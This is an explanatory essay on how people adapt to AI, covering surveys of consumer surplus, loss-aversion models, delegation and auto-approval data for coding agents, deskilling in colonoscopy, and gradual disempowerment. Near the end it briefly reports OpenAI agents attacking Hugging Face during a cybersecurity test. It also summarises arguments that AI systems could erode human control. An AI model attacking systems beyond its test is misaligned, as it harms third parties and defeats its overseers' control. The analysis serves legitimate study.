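The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024, meaning value beyond what they paid for it. Their estimate appeared in a 2025 newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) reproduces the calculation, which multiplies 82 million users by 12 months and by $98, the average amount a user would accept to give up the tools for a month.

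In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked each person whether he or she would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a random sum between $1 and $500. They used the answers to estimate users' willingness to accept. The offers were hypothetical, and each survey used a new sample.

| Survey | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 502 | Not given | $0.52 |
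| July 2025 | 1,491 | $98.00 | $3.39 |
| March 2026 | 1,908 | $124.50 | $11.48 |

The paper also gives the July 2025 median as $2.27. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of users want a lot of money to give up AI, and 12 percent turned down even $500. The December 2024 median was less than a dollar, which suggests that $98 a month may be too high for that year.

Willingness to accept should rise as people come to take AI for granted, but also if AI becomes more useful. The Kőszegi–Rabin model gives an idea of how much a change in the reference point could raise it. Suppose a month of AI is worth $60 to a woman, the same as the shoes, and her gain weight is 1 and her λ is 2.

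| | AI not yet in her reference point | AI fully in her reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Most she would pay for the month | $40 | $60 |
| Least she would accept to go without it | $60 | $90 |

Complete adaptation raises a hypothetical user's willingness to accept by half, but the median in the surveys more than tripled between July 2025 and March 2026. A moving reference point could explain all of that increase only if λ, the loss-aversion coefficient, were nearly 6 and users had gone from no adaptation in July to complete adaptation in March. Better models and heavier use are more likely causes. With other characteristics held constant, the median was about $37 higher for regular users than for infrequent users. The mean rose by only 27 percent, and adaptation could explain all, some or none of that.

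Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, reports that total consumer surplus reached $183 billion a year in July 2026 because there were more users, but that the value per user had fallen slightly since March. New users who don't yet value AI much could have pulled the average down while existing users became more dependent on it. Surveys that question different people each time can't show whether this happened.

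Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked only about willingness to accept, which they consider the right measure for something people already have. In this model, also asking the same people what they would pay, and repeating both questions over time, wouldn't show whether they had adapted to AI or found it more useful. If AI stayed out of the woman's reference point but became worth $90 a month to her, she would pay up to $60 for it and accept no less than $90 to give it up, exactly as if she had adapted. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to give people the same tool for different lengths of time, chosen at random, and then compare their prices.

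### Why nobody can yet put a number on the speed

None of these studies measures how fast people adapt to AI. The idea that they adapt quickly is an inference from how they react to losing it, and each reaction has at least one other plausible cause.

The fraction experiments come closest to a measurement, because a session lasted only about a quarter of an hour. If a changed reference point caused the extra skipping, it must have moved within minutes. But the researchers always withdrew the AI at the same stage, and that stage was too late to reveal the rate. Suppose the reference point for effort follows the partial-adjustment rule, with each assisted problem as one period:

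| Adjustment rate per problem | Gap closed after 2 problems | Gap closed after 12 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 75% | Almost 100% |

After 12 problems, an adaptation rate of 0.3 is almost impossible to distinguish from 0.5. The researchers could tell these rates apart by withdrawing the AI after two problems for some people and after 12 for others, while giving everyone the same practice.

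They would also need to keep observing people after withdrawing the AI. Three unaided problems are too few to show whether the people who had lost GPT-5 would have kept skipping problems or gone back to doing fractions by hand. Without longer observation, we can't estimate a_L, the adjustment rate after a loss, or tell whether people get used to having AI faster than they get used to being without it.

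## Whether people register, resist or come to expect a loss of control to AI

When an AI decides as well as a person would, she can feel the loss of the decision only if she values making it herself, apart from the result. Economists have tested for this by seeing whether people accept worse results in order to decide for themselves.

### What people give up in order to decide

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had people play a game in pairs. One player, the principal, could choose a project herself or leave the choice to a partner whose interests differed from hers. Whoever chose also decided how much effort to put into making the project succeed. Each principal named the lowest effort from her partner at which she would hand over the choice. Her answer identified two gambles she considered equally good, one in which she decided and one in which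 her partner did.

Later, each participant put a cash value on the same two gambles with no decision attached. If participants cared only about the payoffs, the two values should have matched. On average, they valued the gamble they had required for giving up the decision about 17 percent more than the gamble they got by keeping it.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, found a similar preference with a quiz. Participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a question correctly, and separately estimated how likely each answer was to be right. To maximize their expected payoff by their own estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to stay in control. For example, a participant who gives her partner a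 60 percent chance of being right and herself 54 percent, but still bets on herself, gives up 10 percent of her expected earnings.

A substantial minority of people, however, seem to dislike choosing, even when the choice doesn't affect what they can earn.

The principals also had the decision to begin with, so some of the 17 percent may reflect loss aversion. That part would shrink if they stopped expecting to decide. With the gain weight and λ used for the shoes, a woman who would want $18 to give up a decision she expects to keep would pay only $8 to get it back once she had fully adapted to being without it. Her measured premium would then be less than half the original, even though she values the decision as much as before. Loss aversion is less likely to explain the quiz results, because nobody started out with either bet.

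### How much people hand over to AI

In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants negotiated with help from an AI that could advise them, coach them or act for them. They tended to prefer the adviser to the delegate. Those who did said they valued staying "in control", while those who preferred the delegate liked having less to think about. The paper suggests that losing the decision may matter more to people than the extra money a delegate could earn them, but it offers this interpretation only after the fact. Some participants who turned down the AI said they didn't trust it, so people may also refuse to delegate because they expect the AI to do badly.

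*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people delegated more when they believed more strongly that the AI would be right. This held for grammar, travel and image questions, though the link was weakest for images, where people already delegated a lot. To measure a control premium towards AI, a researcher would have to ask people for these beliefs first, as Owens and colleagues did, and then measure how far delegation falls short of what the beliefs justify.

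People may also want to keep only some parts of a decision. In a survey of 289 people in the United States, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that many would let AI do much of a task if they kept oversight, approval or the final say. People who had already used AI for a task were more willing to automate it. They may have got used to automation, but people who like it are also more likely to have tried it.

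### Approving less and interrupting more

Programmers who work with AI agents have to decide many times a day how much to hand over. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands. In early 2026, it asked by default for permission before each action, but users could tell it to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience:

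| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

The increase in automatic approval has at least three possible explanations. Users may have stopped expecting to make each small decision, so their reference point for control has fallen. They may have learned that the agent usually gets things right. Or they may have moved from checking every step to supervising the work as a whole.

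Anthropic favours an explanation that combines trust and supervision. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Their interruptions suggest that people haven't simply given up control, but not all interruptions are supervision. In about 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

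Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session with an AI agent fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The drop in interventions is consistent with the agent having earned people's trust, since they have less reason to step in when the work is going well.

Later figures suggest that users care more about some decisions than others. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they still exercise control over what it sets out to do. Anthropic thinks that many people approve the smaller requests by reflex, which would mean they have more control than they use. All these figures come from a company that sells the agent and benefits if customers let it run longer.

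The comparison between new and experienced users has the same weakness as the taxi data, because the people who remain may differ from those who leave. Suppose 100 users always approve automatically and 400 never do. If all the first 100 reach 750 sessions but only 150 of the others do, the share approving automatically rises from 20 to 40 percent without anyone changing their habits. Following the same people from their first session onward would avoid this problem.

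A visible mistake by the agent would help separate the three explanations. A user who relied on earned trust should go back to approving each step, at least for a while. A supervisor might keep automatic approval but interrupt more often. Someone whose reference point had fallen might do either to prevent further damage, but she wouldn't feel that going back to step-by-step approval restored something she had lost.

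In August 2026, Anthropic replaced permission prompts with an automated check as the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Programmers who start with this default have never had step-by-step approval, so if expectations set the reference point, they won't miss it, even if experienced users do. A future rise in automatic approval could then come from newcomers, without any existing user having adapted.

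### Asking AI what to do

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality, or lead them to leave moral judgements to the AI or act against their own values. Some users asked for the exact words to send to a partner and apparently sent them unchanged.

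Each of the three patterns appeared in severe form in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1 percent of those about software development. They were also more common when users seemed vulnerable. A person in distress may be relieved not to have to decide, whereas the people in experiments who paid to keep control had simple choices and little at stake.

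Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, even within the subjects where they were already most frequent. Users may have grown used to handing over their judgement, they may have become more willing to confide in the AI, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers couldn't tell which, and because they studied each conversation separately, they couldn't see whether any one person had handed over more judgement over time.

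Users gave these conversations more positive ratings than average. But the ratings fell well below average when there were signs that the user had actually acted against her values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't hers. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me". So a person may find it convenient to hand over a decision and recognise the loss only when she sees the result.

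Some people may never notice that they have lost control to AI. When users had apparently adopted false beliefs, their ratings stayed above average, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. This looks more like failing to notice a loss than adapting to one. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to AI isn't always a loss, because people can take advice and still act on their own values.

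### A loss that doctors may not see

People can lose some of their ability to check an AI even if nobody takes a decision away from them. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland performed colonoscopies, some with AI that helped detect growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, says the researchers compared the doctors' colonoscopies without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after.

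Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

An individual doctor would have trouble noticing a decline of this size. The 648 later procedures average about 34 per doctor. A doctor would find adenomas in about ten of those at the old rate and about eight at the new rate. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, and a doctor who misses a growth usually gets no sign of it at the time. She might feel the loss only if someone showed her the whole group's figures.

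The researchers didn't randomly decide who would use AI, so something else may have caused the fall. The patients could have changed. For example, if the doctors used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, they would find fewer among the rest even if their skills hadn't changed. Detection rates could also vary with the season. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue.

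Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. A doctor's ability to spot growths matters more for control because she needs it to catch those the AI misses and to work when the AI is unavailable.

### What people have, expect and want

Surveys can record losses that people don't act on. The Pew Research Center surveyed American adults in August 2024 and June 2025, and the share who said they would like more control over the use of AI in their lives rose from a little over half to about six in ten. In both surveys, close to six in ten said they had little or no control over whether AI played a part in their lives.

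These answers don't look like contentment, but they also don't show that people want as much control as they used to, because a person can ask for "more" even as the amount she considers enough shrinks. The table gives invented scores out of ten for two women who start out alike and then each lose half of their control.

| | Control she has | Control she expects to have | Control she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
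| Both women at the start | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Later, if she is resigned | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Later, if she has largely accepted the loss | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Both women would tell Pew, at the start and later, that they want more control. The resigned woman expects less than she did but still wants 9, while the other woman now wants only slightly more than she has. To tell them apart, a survey organisation would have to ask all three questions on a fixed scale and keep asking them for years, preferably with the same people.

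If the resigned woman's reference point is what she expects, she no longer feels a loss, although she would welcome getting control back. If it is what she wants, it works like the sit-up targets Sally and Trish set themselves, and she will keep feeling that she has fallen short. She would want control back in either case, so asking what she wishes for can't show by itself whether her reference point has moved.

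### Alarm after sudden incidents

Some people clearly register a loss of control to AI, or the threat of one. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that AI companies coordinate on the pace of progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the pace needed managing, according to the news agency ANI.

The essay appeared about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had later paused part of its training. Incidents like this are easier to notice than a gradual decline in control. Like the woman who noticed nothing for 20 months, people who had paid little attention to AI may feel a loss all at once after such an attack. Their alarm would not show that they had minded the decline all along.

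The executives also worried mainly about whether developers can control their systems. A person might share that worry and still be happy to let an assistant choose her electricity supplier.

### When one side gains what the other loses

Political scientists used the idea that people adapt faster to gains than to losses to explain conflict well before Arkes and colleagues measured this asymmetry with share prices. Robert Jervis, in *Political Implications of Loss Aversion* (1992), and Jack Levy, in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997), applied the idea to states. A state that takes territory soon regards it as its own, while the state that lost it still wants it back. Each then believes it is defending what belongs to it, and both may take large risks to avoid a loss.

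Suppose one state takes 10 units of land from another, and both adapt according to the partial-adjustment rule. Each year, the winner closes half of the remaining gap between its reference point and the land it now holds, while the loser closes a tenth. After three years, the winner's reference point includes 8.75 of the 10 units and the loser's still includes about 7.3. Together they feel entitled to about 16 units when only 10 exist. If both adapted at the same rate, their claims would always add up to 10.

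The evidence for the claim is thin. When Jervis and Levy wrote, it rested largely on experiments about the endowment effect and on historical cases. Historians can nearly always find a government that still wanted a province it had lost, but the government may have wanted it for its harbour or coal, or because voters did. Nobody can observe a state's reference point directly. The later share-price experiments support the asymmetry in individuals, but they used small sums and its size is in doubt. The results also may not apply to governments, which can use schools, maps and anniversaries to keep a loss in people's minds long after those who experienced it have died.

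Still, the argument brings out something missing from the example of the woman with the assistant, who both gained the convenience and lost the control. In many organisations, some people gain and others lose. A bank that lets AI decide on loans may soon treat this as normal, while customers who used to argue their case to a manager still expect someone to hear them. If the asymmetry holds, such changes should cause lasting disputes. But customers, unlike a state, may have no institution to remind them of what they lost, and new customers will never have known the manager.

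### Losing influence whether or not people adapt

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over society without a sudden takeover by AI. In Sharma and colleagues' summary of the argument, AI systems will increasingly outcompete people for roles in the economy and culture. As these systems depend less on people, people will become less able to keep them in line with human values. People will also have fewer ways to act, which will make the loss harder to reverse.

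This argument doesn't depend on people getting used to anything. Competition drives the change, so a company may replace its staff because its rivals have done so, even if its customers, workers and managers dislike the result. People's leverage also depends on whether others need them. Clerks who go on strike can close a tax office that relies on their work, but not one that can run without them, however angry they are.

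Adaptation could still affect how the process unfolds, because resistance works best while companies and governments need people. Those who adapt slowly may object early enough to keep some roles for themselves, whereas the same objections might achieve little later.

Sharma and colleagues expect that before people compete directly with independent AI systems, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If members of these teams let the AI's judgements replace their own, the work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be in charge. An employee might approve every document and be pleased with how quickly the work gets done. Her satisfaction wouldn't show that she still had influence over the work, nor would she gain influence by being unhappy.
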